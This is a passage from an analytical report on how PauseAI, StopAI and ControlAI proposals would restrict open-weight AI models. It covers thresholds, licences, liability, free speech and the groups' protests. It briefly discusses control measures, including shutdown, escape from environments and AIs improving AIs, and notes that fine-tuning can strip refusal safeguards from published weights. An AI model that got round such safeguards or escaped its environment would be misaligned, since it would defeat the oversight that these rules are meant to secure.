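The third model, Kimi K2, came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025. It has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token to save computation, so the rule applies only to those 32 billion. With 15.5 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

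| Model | Weights | Training FLOP | MMLU score | Strictest PauseAI rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | about 8 × 10²³ | about 69% | Approval of training and of deployment |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85% to 89%, depending on version and method | No training without guaranteed safety (computing limit) |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | about 3 × 10²⁴ | above 86% | No training without guaranteed safety (capability limit, and narrowly the weight limit) |

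Llama 2 70B, the largest version of the model Elmore's protesters opposed, is below all three limits. Meta would still have needed permission to train it, but could then have published it if the agency found no dangerous capabilities. Richard Ngo thought Llama 2 was not dangerous enough to protest against, and the thresholds PauseAI later published are consistent with his view.

Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the computing limit. The MMLU test alone would have left room for argument, since Meta reported 85.2% for the base version and 87.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. A regulator would also have had to predict the score, because the rule applies before training begins. Computing is easier to check in advance because the developer has to plan and pay for it.

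PauseAI needs more than one limit because a model like Kimi K2 can stay well under the computing limit and still score higher on MMLU than GPT-4 did. Its successor, Kimi K3, is among the strongest open-weight models of 2026. It would exceed PauseAI's limits whatever its size, because it would fail the capability test and any one of the three conditions is enough.

These results bear on the claim in PauseAI's *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would remain legal under the proposal. This is probably true if you count systems, because most AI is narrow, but it is much less true of the general models that people now download. A fixed score limit covers more of these models every year as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, and the most useful open-weight models are mostly above the limit already.

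### StopAI's demands

StopAI's undated proposal, which cites events up to the end of 2024, includes a demand to "ban the open-source proliferation of large AI models". StopAI does not define "large" or argue for the ban, and only links to the website of the Meta protest in a footnote. The demand is one of five listed under current harms, along with a ban on AI in mass surveillance.

StopAI's first demand is that governments shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy the existing ones and ban them permanently. It defines general-purpose models as those that match or exceed GPT-4. As a first step, it wants governments to destroy any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover Llama 3.1 405B without a separate rule against publishing weights.

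The line about open source would affect a model like Llama 2 70B, which falls below both the first computing limit and the ability of GPT-4. The effect would be small, because StopAI also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. People could legally own Llama 2 but could not use it for its only function, generating text.

StopAI then wants to lower the computing limit to 10¹² FLOP for anything that uses neural networks, to allow for training methods that need less computing. This figure looks like a mistake, because StopAI compares it to the 80 teraFLOPs of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's figure is the number of operations per second, while the limit is a total. An ordinary graphics card performs 10¹² operations in about a second. By the rule of thumb above, training a tiny network with a million weights would exceed the limit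 after fewer than 200,000 examples. StopAI hopes to allow specialised tools, but a cap this low would rule out nearly all of them, including the cancer-detecting systems that PauseAI exempts. StopAI concedes that a fast phase-out could make infrastructure collapse, but prefers that to extinction.

StopAI also demands that companies devoted to general-purpose AI be disbanded and that computer hardware be tracked as governments track supplies for nuclear weapons. It wants an American agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Such an agency could never approve a powerful model, open or closed, so StopAI has no need for the tests and permits that PauseAI demands.

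The demand to destroy existing models is hard to reconcile with the footnote about proliferation. If nobody can recall published weights, no government can be sure of destroying Llama 3.1 405B, which people have copied all over the world. Tracking hardware would help with the largest models, since 405 billion weights need about 400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, far more than a home computer has. It would do little about models that fit on a laptop.

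### Approval and liability after a file has been copied

An approval requirement works best before release, when the agency can refuse and the weights stay with the developer. It works less well if the agency changes its mind about an open-weight model it has already approved, because it could not withdraw the weights. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change over time and warns against relying fully on tests. A careful official would therefore have to judge an open-weight model in advance against dangers that nobody had yet listed. Such an official might well refuse every strong open-weight model, which would turn a rule that looks neutral on paper into an implied ban.

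Rules that ignore weights can also have the opposite effect. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch, so such models are in effect exempt from a proposed requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Lawmakers could make shutdown ability a condition of release, which no open-weight model could meet, or require it only for models that a company runs, which would exempt open-weight models. PauseAI's text leaves this kind of question to whoever drafts the treaty.

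A country that refuses approval must also deal with weights published elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports safety reviews with a ban on models that fail them, but admits that many people think such a ban is impossible to enforce. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications, warns in *Policy Approaches* that the risks will persist whatever the United States does unless other countries able to build such models restrict them too.

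This is a strong objection to a national rule but a weaker one to the treaty PauseAI mainly wants. PauseAI also urges individual countries, and California in particular, to act now. A pause on training in California would stop some of the world's most capable models from being made, but a California rule on publishing weights would still let Californians download Chinese models.

The NTIA's discussion also shows that size thresholds can miss harmful models. The open-weight models that people use to make abuse imagery have well under 10 billion parameters, the minimum in the American definition of a "dual-use foundation model". PauseAI's example of 1 billion parameters is a tenth of that, and its deployment test has no minimum size. That test covers "dangerous capabilities", but PauseAI leaves the list of them to future standards, so it is unclear whether the test would stop an image generator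 that can make such images.

PauseAI also proposes holding the creators of models liable for criminal acts committed with their systems, and lists this among measures that slow development. Liability would be a greater risk for a developer that publishes weights, because it cannot cut off a customer who uses the model to commit crimes. A large company with assets to lose might decide never to publish them.

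The clause is hard to apply after a crime, though. A phishing email does not show which model wrote it. The criminal may have used a version that several strangers had modified, and PauseAI's phrase "AI model creators" could mean the original company or the person who removed the safeguards. The clause would also do little to deter a developer who is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad.

The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for development as an "abnormally dangerous activity", so victims would not have to prove negligence. A court would still need to know whose model caused the harm. Jeremy Howard's objection also applies, since a maker of general-purpose tools cannot foresee every use. Liability for weights would therefore mainly discourage wealthy developers from publishing them, and it would offer victims much less.

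### Weights, algorithms and the First Amendment

In the United States, a developer barred by the government from publishing could argue in court that publication is speech protected by the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and favour restricting dangerous models, so their paper is a sympathetic assessment of how such rules would fare in court.

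Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein needed a licence under export law to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his own research, and a federal district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling as not protecting object code, the machine instructions that people do not normally read. They note that the case is not binding and that later courts have looked at how functional the software is.

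By that reasoning, weights have a weak claim to protection as speech. They are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies, and nobody learns an idea by reading them. The counterargument is that researchers do study weights, and publish them so that others can check their results. The NTIA notes that some commenters consider sharing weights protected speech, as some courts have found for open-source software. No court has settled the question, and a judge might distinguish a scientist who posts a small model with a paper from a company that releases a product.

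The legal risk also depends on the type of restriction. American courts are wary of prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher classify an approval system for releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, similar to a licensing scheme, and expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair. They classify a system that keeps AI research secret as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

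PauseAI asks governments to consider limiting the publication of training algorithms. This is the part of its programme most exposed to a constitutional challenge in the United States. A limit on publishing weights, which the proposal never mentions, would be easier to defend. In 2024 and 2025 PauseAI compared the limit on algorithms to government bans on illegal pornographic media. The comparison does not help in an American court, because the First Amendment clearly protects scientific papers but does not protect obscenity or child abuse imagery.

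The April 2026 version uses biosecurity as its comparison, where PauseAI claims that limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. Mark and Scher give a historical case that supports the idea. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld papers on nuclear fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the wrong result from their own measurements of graphite, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. The case shows that secrecy can slow a rival, but because the physicists withheld their papers voluntarily, it doesn't show whether a government may compel secrecy. Mark and Scher regard the later Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research, as the closest precedent for AI.

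StopAI's demand for a ban on all AI-generated text would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models, so the ban would restrict the speech of everyone who uses one. StopAI also demands that AI never infringe on free speech, and does not explain how the two demands fit together.

Mark and Scher argue that an approval system would need a new act of Congress even if it survived a free-speech challenge, because courts will not let an agency claim such broad powers under existing law. They also worry that the usual rulemaking process is too slow for AI. Delay would do more harm with released weights than with closed models, because copies people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

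## What ControlAI's A Narrow Path would prohibit

PauseAI leaves most policy writing to organisations such as ControlAI, which published its main plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. In response to the risk of extinction from AI, the plan would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years (Miotti, davekasten [David Kasten] and Tolga, 2024).

The plan's summary does not mention model weights or open source, and neither do the policy briefs in which ControlAI later turned the plan into proposals for national regulators. None of these texts explicitly bans weight release, but they may do so implicitly, because several of their conditions assume that somebody can switch off, confine or delete a model after its release. Read strictly, the conditions would stop developers from publishing the weights of any model large enough to need a licence, though a looser reading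 would let a company such as Meta meet most of them and go on publishing.

### Three phases and four conditions

In Phase 0, "Safety", each country would pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. ControlAI expects these measures, if governments carry them out correctly, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the national bans survive rivalry between states and rogue projects by governments or private groups. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually have very powerful AI they can control.

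Phase 0 has four safety conditions. AIs may not improve other AIs. They may not be capable of breaking out of the environment they run in. Nobody may build an "unbounded" AI, meaning roughly one whose behaviour its developers cannot predict and vouch for. No AI may have enough general intelligence to become superhuman at general tasks.

All four prohibitions concern what a model can do, not who has a copy. This makes sense if the main danger is the first superintelligence. In *The Narrow Path questions and answers*, DW (2024) compares a "winner takes all" outcome to the fertilisation of an egg, where the first sperm to arrive ends the contest. If superintelligence worked that way, stopping every developer from building it would matter far more than deciding who may download weaker models.

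Published weights could still undermine a 20-year ban, because a private group could start from a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. Every model published before Phase 0 would stay in circulation for the whole 20 years, while computers got faster and fine-tuning methods improved. The summary contains no measures for dealing with these copies.

### The three licences

ControlAI details its licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for use in any country. Its British brief has the same licences and thresholds, as does its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which it sent to the White House's science office on 14 March 2025.

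The regulator would develop from the AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and other countries set up to study advanced models. ControlAI wants governments to give the institutes legal powers and independence. The American regulator would be outside the Department of Commerce, under commissioners from both parties, and could fund itself with fees from the companies it regulates.

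| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Show how they will reduce risks, including how they would shut down a system that poses unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None of its own | Keep modified versions within the safety rules |

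#### Training

ControlAI's training threshold is the same as PauseAI's limit on computing, but ControlAI would let a developer cross it with a licence. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that amount, so Meta would have needed a licence. Llama 2 70B and Kimi K2 fall below the threshold. ControlAI also wants the regulator to cover models above "compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks", but it names no test or score for the benchmarks and doesn't make clear whether a model must exceed both. If exceeding one is enough, Kimi K2 might need a licence despite falling below the training threshold.

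The shutdown duty is the main obstacle to publishing weights. A developer can stop the training run and delete the files before release, but afterwards it can switch off only its own servers. Meta could have written a procedure for those servers, and a lenient regulator might have accepted it. A stricter regulator would have to reject it because it would not work on copies that other people run. The stricter reading seems closer to ControlAI's purpose, since the procedure is supposed to deal with systems that pose unacceptable risk, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous on somebody else's machine. On that reading, the training licence implicitly bans publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

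#### Compute

The compute licence puts no duty on a developer who publishes weights, unless the developer also owns the data centre. It would limit who could train a large model unnoticed. A facility running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second needs 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold, and longer in practice because real facilities run below their top speed. The same facility could train Llama 2 70B, which used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, in roughly three months. A company just under the compute threshold could therefore train a model of that size and publish it without either licence.

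Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. The licensing limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second equals about 100 Nvidia H100s, a chip many companies used for AI in 2024. A server with eight of them has enough memory for a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B and runs at less than a tenth of that speed. Someone who owned such a server could run the model without anyone checking their identity. Someone who rented it from a large cloud provider would have to give a name, but the provider could not tell from the name which model they were running.

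#### Application

The application licence comes closest to regulating what people do with weights after downloading them. Under the general brief, anyone who develops an application with a licensed model needs this licence, and the regulator checks that modified versions still meet the safety rules. The American version also requires the applicant to declare the purpose and economic sector. ControlAI says this would stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for one narrow use.

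The owner of a closed model could ask for the licence before giving a customer access. A company that publishes weights has no contact with most of the people who use them. It could comply fully, because the duty to get a licence falls on the users, but users who meant harm would not apply for one.

The general brief leaves another gap by granting automatic approval to applications that involve "no significant capability upgrades". Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing requests adds no new capability, because the model could already do what it had refused to do. An official who applied the rule literally might therefore have to approve it. The American version also requires the application to be substantially similar to one already licensed, which would give the regulator a reason to refuse. A rule written with open weights in mind would probably have mentioned safeguards explicitly.

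### The four prohibitions

ControlAI's briefs turn the four conditions into prohibitions that apply to models of any size, including those too small to need a licence. Under the general brief, the regulator could punish a developer by withdrawing its licences, deleting its AI systems and bringing criminal charges. Deletion would remove only the copies on the developer's own computers. The regulator could still bring criminal charges against a developer that had published a prohibited model, if the developer was within the country's jurisdiction.

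#### Superintelligence

A Narrow Path would explicitly prohibit building AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. If the ban worked, there would be no superintelligent weights to publish. Developers would still be free to publish weaker models and narrow ones. ControlAI told the US government that there were many kinds of narrow AI the government could safely build, including AI for cancer research.

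A general model just below the limit is the difficult case. Its developer might lawfully release its weights, and other people could then fine-tune it, connect it to better tools or run many copies together. If one of those combinations passed the limit, it would be prohibited, but its main component would already be on thousands of computers. To prevent this, a regulator would need a margin of safety for open-weight models, which ControlAI does not propose.

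#### Unbounded AI

A Narrow Path would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which the general brief defines as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". A developer can argue that a model lacks a capability, or that it has the capability and won't use it. The first argument can still hold after the weights are released if the model is too weak to gain the capability through fine-tuning. The second usually depends on refusal training, filters or monitoring, which anyone with the weights can remove or avoid.

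ControlAI's rule would therefore treat open and closed models differently once they had dangerous abilities. OpenAI could point to its safeguards and might get approval for a closed model that could help with a cyberattack, but Meta could not get approval for an equally capable model with published weights. Neither model would pass PauseAI's deployment test, which depends only on what a model can do. Under ControlAI's rule, developers could still publish the weights of weak models.

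The safety case also covers development, so a developer would have to write one before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. An honest developer who intended to publish the weights would have to consider every modification that other people might make. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for a strong general-purpose model.

#### Breaking out

The general brief requires that AI systems "must not be able to escape" their designated environments, while the American version requires that they "must not escape" them. Both also forbid access to outside systems and networks, even with permission, when the regulator considers the access unsafe by design.

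A rule about ability would require the developer to show that the model lacks the hacking skills needed to escape. The developer could then publish the weights, with the same caveat that fine-tuning might add those skills. A rule about behaviour would apply mostly to whoever runs the model, since they choose the computer and whether to connect it to the internet. The publisher of the weights might then not be in breach if someone else's copy escaped.

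A published model also has no designated environment, because each person who downloads it chooses one. ControlAI seems to have written the rule for models that a company keeps in its own data centre. A regulator could apply it to open weights by assuming the worst environment anyone might choose, which would in effect ban publishing any model with strong hacking skills.

#### AIs improving AIs

The last prohibition would stop anyone from using AI to build or upgrade other AI, and it specifically covers systems "not directly written by humans". This would restrict closed developers at least as much as open ones. ControlAI says the leading companies plan to hand over much of their own research to AI once they can, which the rule would forbid.

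A company could comply and still publish a model, as long as it did not use AI to improve the model in training. It could not stop others from using the published copy to write training code or produce training data for a new model. A closed developer can ban such uses in its terms of service and look for violations, though customers may evade these controls. If the regulator held publishers responsible for foreseeable uses, this condition too would become an implied ban on publication, since engineers will predictably use a good coding model to build AI. If it held users responsible instead, publication would remain legal, but the rule would be almost impossible to enforce outside large laboratories.

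### Shutdown orders and security standards

Besides the licence holders' own procedures, both briefs propose an AI Safety Board that could order models and applications to be shut down. The board would also set the thresholds and could change them as the technology developed. An order to shut down a closed model would go to a single company, while an order covering a published model would have to go to everyone who had a copy, or to the data centres where people were running it.

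One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought that cloud providers and developers might hesitate to use a kill switch because it would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. On reflection, the reader took this to be the idea behind the plan's "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", which are controls built into the chips.

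Controls of this kind matter for open weights because a regulator that could disable chips remotely could stop a published model from running on them, no matter who has a copy. Regulators could then allow publication of some models that a rule based on files would have to forbid. Every owner of an advanced chip would also have to accept that a government can switch it off, which is close to the surveillance of personal computers that Jeremy Howard feared. Older chips would not have these controls.

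The American submission also asks for standards on cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats, which would protect weights from theft. It would be odd for a government to require a company to protect its weights from theft and then let the company publish them. A regulator could resolve this by applying the standards only to models that a company chooses to keep private, or by requiring models above a certain strength to stay private. ControlAI does not say which it would prefer.

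### The argument over "found systems"

One commenter on the forum post announcing the plan thought the condition against AIs improving AIs was not worth including, because it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed and would be either too unpopular for any government to adopt or too weak to matter. The commenter preferred a less demanding version of the plan, with the other three conditions and more policies that react to problems as they appear.

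ControlAI replied that it had reduced the burden by limiting the rule to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation rather than write themselves. It said the rule covered only a very small part of AI activity and left most harmless software alone.

Another reader of *A Narrow Path* asked whether the definition would include nearly every useful AI system at the time, including ChatGPT. Developers don't write the weights of modern models by hand. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the model's errors. The reader concluded that the rule was still fairly onerous. ControlAI did not answer in the thread.

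The reader was right that Llama 2 and ChatGPT are found systems under the definition and a spreadsheet is not. ControlAI's reply may be true of software as a whole, most of which involves no training, but people who complained about the burden were thinking of modern AI. The reader's conclusion needs qualifying, because the condition does not forbid found systems themselves. People could still use ChatGPT to plan a holiday, but an engineer who asked it to fix a fault in training code might breach the condition. The burden depends on how much help counts as "improving" another AI, and the briefs don't define the word.

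The later wording is also broader. ControlAI told its critic that the measure applied only to found systems, but the briefs prohibit AIs from improving other AIs, "particularly" those that people did not write. A program written by a language model is neither found nor human-written, because optimisation did not produce it directly and no human wrote it. Such software is now common, and ControlAI's own writers say that developers use AI for most software tasks.

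### Data centres and better algorithms

Another commenter, who had just written a rival plan, thought A Narrow Path's main weakness was its reliance on large data centres. If researchers find better algorithms, they can reach the same ability with less computing, and a regulator who watches only the biggest facilities will miss them. ControlAI didn't reply to this in the thread either.

ControlAI has since accepted the premise. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a 2026 post by Leahy and Alfour on its website, argues against a ban on new American data centres partly because companies could spend the money on algorithms instead. It cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs around $73. Some of this fall, of more than 500 times, must come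 from cheaper and faster chips, so the figures overstate the gains from algorithms alone.

By the same reasoning, ControlAI's licensing threshold would weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that used to need 10²⁵, and would no longer need a training licence. ControlAI's briefs partly address this, since the board can lower the threshold and the four prohibitions apply below it. But lowering the threshold would bring more universities and small companies under the licensing rules every few years, and the prohibitions are useful only if the regulator knows that a model exists.

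On that last point, open weights are easier to police than secret projects, because anyone can download and test a published model. A regulator would soon learn what the model could do, but by then the regulator could not get the weights back.

Another reader checked the sources in the plan's introduction and found adequate support for about half the factual claims. For the claim that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity, the plan cited a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true and that such sourcing was normal in advocacy. A different reader replied that missing references do not make a claim dishonest. The objection does not affect the licensing rules, but legislators considering a 20-year prohibition would reasonably want better evidence for it.

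### The red-teaming sprint

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited participants to look for flaws in the plan. Longterm Wiki has a copy of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six policies and found vague definitions, weak technical grounding and too few incentives for states to sign a treaty.

The complaint about definitions is fair, at least for the briefs. Whether a person may publish weights depends on the meaning of "shutdown", "environment", "application" and "improve", and ControlAI defines none of these terms precisely enough to decide a case. Developers of open models therefore cannot tell whether ControlAI wants them to stop publishing weights, though some vagueness is normal in a short brief because lawmakers and regulators fill in the details later.

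Another entrant considered how the plan would work in China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. The plan gives national regulators wide powers and expects them to be independent of politics. The entrant doubted that regulators could be independent under one-party rule, and expected local officials to protect successful companies in their regions. The entrant's alternative was based on China's civil nuclear industry, where agencies inside party-led ministries work with international inspectors.

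The same entrant described how a laboratory might avoid the computing threshold by training several smaller models, each below the limit, and merging them later. This would be especially hard to deal with when weights are published, because several laboratories could legally release their smaller models and someone unconnected to them could do the merging. The scenario's weakest point is its assumption that the merged system would be far more capable than its parts.

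The entrant also thought China would have less reason to stay in a treaty once it could make its own advanced chips. One proposed remedy was to reward members with exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests. That reward would be worth little if companies were publishing comparable models, so a treaty that relied on it would need some limit on weight release, even if it were meant only to address superintelligence.

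Open-weight developers might also object that the plan would concentrate power. Its later phase includes GUARD, an international research project. One commenter compared the idea to the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell subscriptions to its models, as companies do now. Howard's argument that closed development concentrates power would apply strongly to an organisation with a legal monopoly. ControlAI could answer that an international body would be accountable to many governments rather than to a company's owners. How convincing that is depends on which governments controlled it.

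### Later statements on open source

ControlAI turned the plan into a lobbying campaign called the Direct Institutional Plan. According to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI has written briefs for particular countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States. Superintelligence remains the main target. The clearest later statement about open models is in the data-centre post by Gabriel Alfour and Conjecture's Connor Leahy.

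*A Narrow Path* lists "releasing open-source software" first among the ways American AI companies have undermined national security. The list also includes publishing key techniques in research papers and offering everyone models that have strong hacking abilities and only superficial safeguards. The paper argues that companies have been giving strategic assets to the country's opponents for years, and that the government would never let Lockheed Martin publish the critical details of the F-35 fighter.

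The case made at the Meta protest and Miotti's 2024 reply to Mark Zuckerberg both concerned criminals and terrorists, whereas Leahy and Alfour worry mainly about rival states, especially China. Their argument may appeal to American politicians who are not concerned about extinction, but it has two problems as a case against open weights. Chinese companies already publish strong models, so an American ban would deny China less than it would have in 2023. The post also says that China has copied closed American models by training its own systems on their answers, which suggests that keeping weights private gives limited protection.

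Leahy and Alfour do not ask for a ban on weight release. They want each country to prohibit superintelligence even if no others do. They oppose unilateral bans on "precursors", which include computing hardware and existing AI systems, because these have military, scientific and economic uses. Instead, they want international agreements on precursors that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

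By Leahy and Alfour's own reasoning, however, weight release could be an exception. Halting data centre construction means giving something up while rivals carry on. If a country instead bans its companies from publishing weights, it keeps the models and withholds them from its rivals, although its own researchers and small businesses lose access. Leahy and Alfour do not draw this conclusion. They suggest sanctions against countries that build data centres above a certain size or automate too much of their economies, but none against countries that let companies publish weights.

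The British bill is the most likely place for a restriction on releasing weights to appear. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a draft, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, that would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin negotiations on an international agreement. Out-Law News quotes one supporter describing superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", which fits a model on a company's servers better than one downloaded to a personal computer. The description does not specify whether published weights count as a precursor. Leahy and Alfour's definition would include them, so if the bill used it, the power to restrict precursors could cover the release of weights without naming it.

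## How often the groups campaigned on weight release, 2023 to 2026

ControlAI's plan, like PauseAI's proposal, would restrict open weights mostly as a side effect of other rules, and weight release seems to be a similarly secondary issue in the groups' campaigns. There is no record of any of the three organising another protest mainly about weight release in the three years after the one at Meta's office. By 2026, people who shared the groups' fears were openly arguing about whether anyone should organise such protests.

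### Protests and campaigns after the Meta protest

PauseAI describes each of its protests in a sentence or so on its website. It names the countries that took part in its larger events but gives no head counts.

| Date | Organiser | Target | Turnout | Main demand | Weight release among the demands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | PauseAI | British AI Safety Summit, from several countries | No count | Pause | Not advertised |
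| Autumn 2023 | ControlAI | The same summit, through advertising in London | Does not apply | Limits on AI smarter than humans | Not advertised |
| 1 November 2023 | PauseAI | The summit itself, at Bletchley Park | No count | Pause | Not advertised |
| 12 February 2024 | PauseAI and No AGI | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count | Pause; end work with the Pentagon | No |
| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI | AI Seoul Summit, from 13 countries | No count | Pause | Not advertised |
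| From October 2024 | ControlAI | Lawmakers | Over 300 meetings in all by 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Implied at most |
| November 2024 | PauseAI | International protest | No count | Pause | Not advertised |
| February 2025 | PauseAI | Paris AI summit | No count | Make safety the summit's focus | Not advertised |
| February 2025 | StopAI | OpenAI, San Francisco (blockade) | Three arrests | Permanent ban on AGI | One line of its written proposal |
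| June 2025 | PauseAI | Google DeepMind, London | Its biggest until then, no count | Keep safety promises | Not advertised |
| 25 July 2025 | StopAI | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count | Government closure of OpenAI | One line of its written proposal |
| September 2025 | Three hunger strikers | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | One and two | Stop the race to more powerful AI | Not advertised |
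| March 2026 | PauseAI members, QuitGPT and others | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Pause if the other leading companies do | Not advertised |
| September 2026 | ControlAI | British and American lawmakers | Does not apply | Ban on superintelligence | Not advertised |

"Not advertised" is a weaker finding than "No", because a one-sentence summary can leave out a minor demand, and some protesters may well have carried signs about open-source AI. The summaries do show what the organisers wanted people to protest about.

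PauseAI listed 15 protests between May 2023 and February 2024, against targets such as Microsoft, OpenAI, the United Nations and the British government. Only the one at Meta is known to have been about weights. By January 2026 the group's website had close to 100 pages, including one on AI's environmental impact and one on the use of AI in hacking, but none had weights or open source in its title or summary.

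#### OpenAI, February 2024

The "No" in the row for the February 2024 protest at OpenAI is firm because the organisers' full call survives. PauseAI (2024) began with the company's aim of building AI smarter than humans, quoted Sam Altman's view that developers should slow down if models improve in ways nobody fully understands, and mentioned that more than 33,000 people had signed the open letter asking for a pause.

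The organisers' most specific demand was that OpenAI drop the Pentagon and accept no military clients. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI had removed wording from its usage policy that barred military uses, and a week later Time reported that it would work with the Pentagon. The organisers argued that a company that rewrites its ethical limits when they become inconvenient "cannot be trusted". Sam Kirchner of No AGI also raised what he called "the Psychological Threat": many people find meaning in their work and would lose it to AGI even if AGI harmed nobody.

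Holly Elmore had planned to limit her next events to the single message of a pause, but the organisers were evidently willing to add a second demand. They chose the Pentagon demand because it fitted a protest against OpenAI. A demand about weights would not have fitted, because OpenAI was keeping its strong models private.

PauseAI's *Organizing a protest* advises volunteers to have "a clear ask", adds that a pause is "pretty clear", and suggests making the ask more specific to the time and place. At Google DeepMind in June 2025, protesters complained specifically that the company had broken its safety promises, and PauseAI published a letter from British parliamentarians asking the company to honour them. Under this approach, protesters would raise weight release at a company known for publishing weights, most obviously Meta, but none of the later protests targeted Meta.

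Organisers have since behaved as though they agreed with the commenter who told Elmore in 2023 that she had picked the wrong company.

#### The summit protests

PauseAI held its largest international protests around government summits. In *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, Gordon (2024) reported protests in 13 countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway, in the week before the Seoul summit. PauseAI describes the Paris protests as larger still, with Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joining.

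PauseAI asked the governments at the summit for a pause, not a rule on releasing weights. This is consistent with its written view that rules on release offer little protection against extinction compared with rules on training. A summit would still have been a sensible place to ask for a rule on weights, since a national rule can't stop releases in other countries and an agreement between governments might.

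#### StopAI and the hunger strikes

StopAI's blockades and protests sought to close OpenAI. For its "Close OpenAI!" protest on 25 July 2025, the group said that the company threatened "our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives" and demanded that the American government shut it down. Closing OpenAI would also end its releases of weights. StopAI's proposal included an explicit demand about the "open-source proliferation" of large models, but there is no sign that the group organised an event around it.

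In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, giving activists who protested at its office the same grievance that had led Elmore to protest at Meta's. In September, however, protesters made other demands. Guido Reichstadter, StopAI's co-founder, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to stop racing towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London to get its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to a halt if the other companies agreed to one.

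Trazzi later said, in a remark that thezvi quotes, that he had seen private messages from two of the four leading AI chief executives in favour of a coordinated slowdown. Nobody else can check this, but it explains why he asked for a conditional promise. If the companies are willing to slow down but afraid to do it alone, they give up little by promising to do it only if everybody else does.

#### The march of March 2026

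Protesters on the "Stop the AI Race" march past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made nearly the same demand. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, put the turnout at nearly 200, about eight times Elmore's figure for the Meta protest. The marchers included academics, former employees of AI companies, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, which urges people to give up AI tools. Dada's wording of the demand is muddled (companies should halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause"), but the organisers seem to have wanted each company to promise to pause if the others did.

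They complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions, and that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments while becoming a for-profit company. Two of the three companies on the route had published weights by then, OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b and xAI for its first Grok model, but Dada records no complaint about either release. None of the companies responded publicly.

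The marchers do not seem to have discussed a weakness in the conditional demand. If only the leading companies pause, and the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Casper and colleagues estimate, the developers of those models could reach the frontier within a year and release their models. Unless the demand implicitly covers these developers, many of whom are Chinese, the pause may not last long.

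By March 2026 PauseAI was also announcing what it called the largest AI safety protest ever, in London.

#### ControlAI
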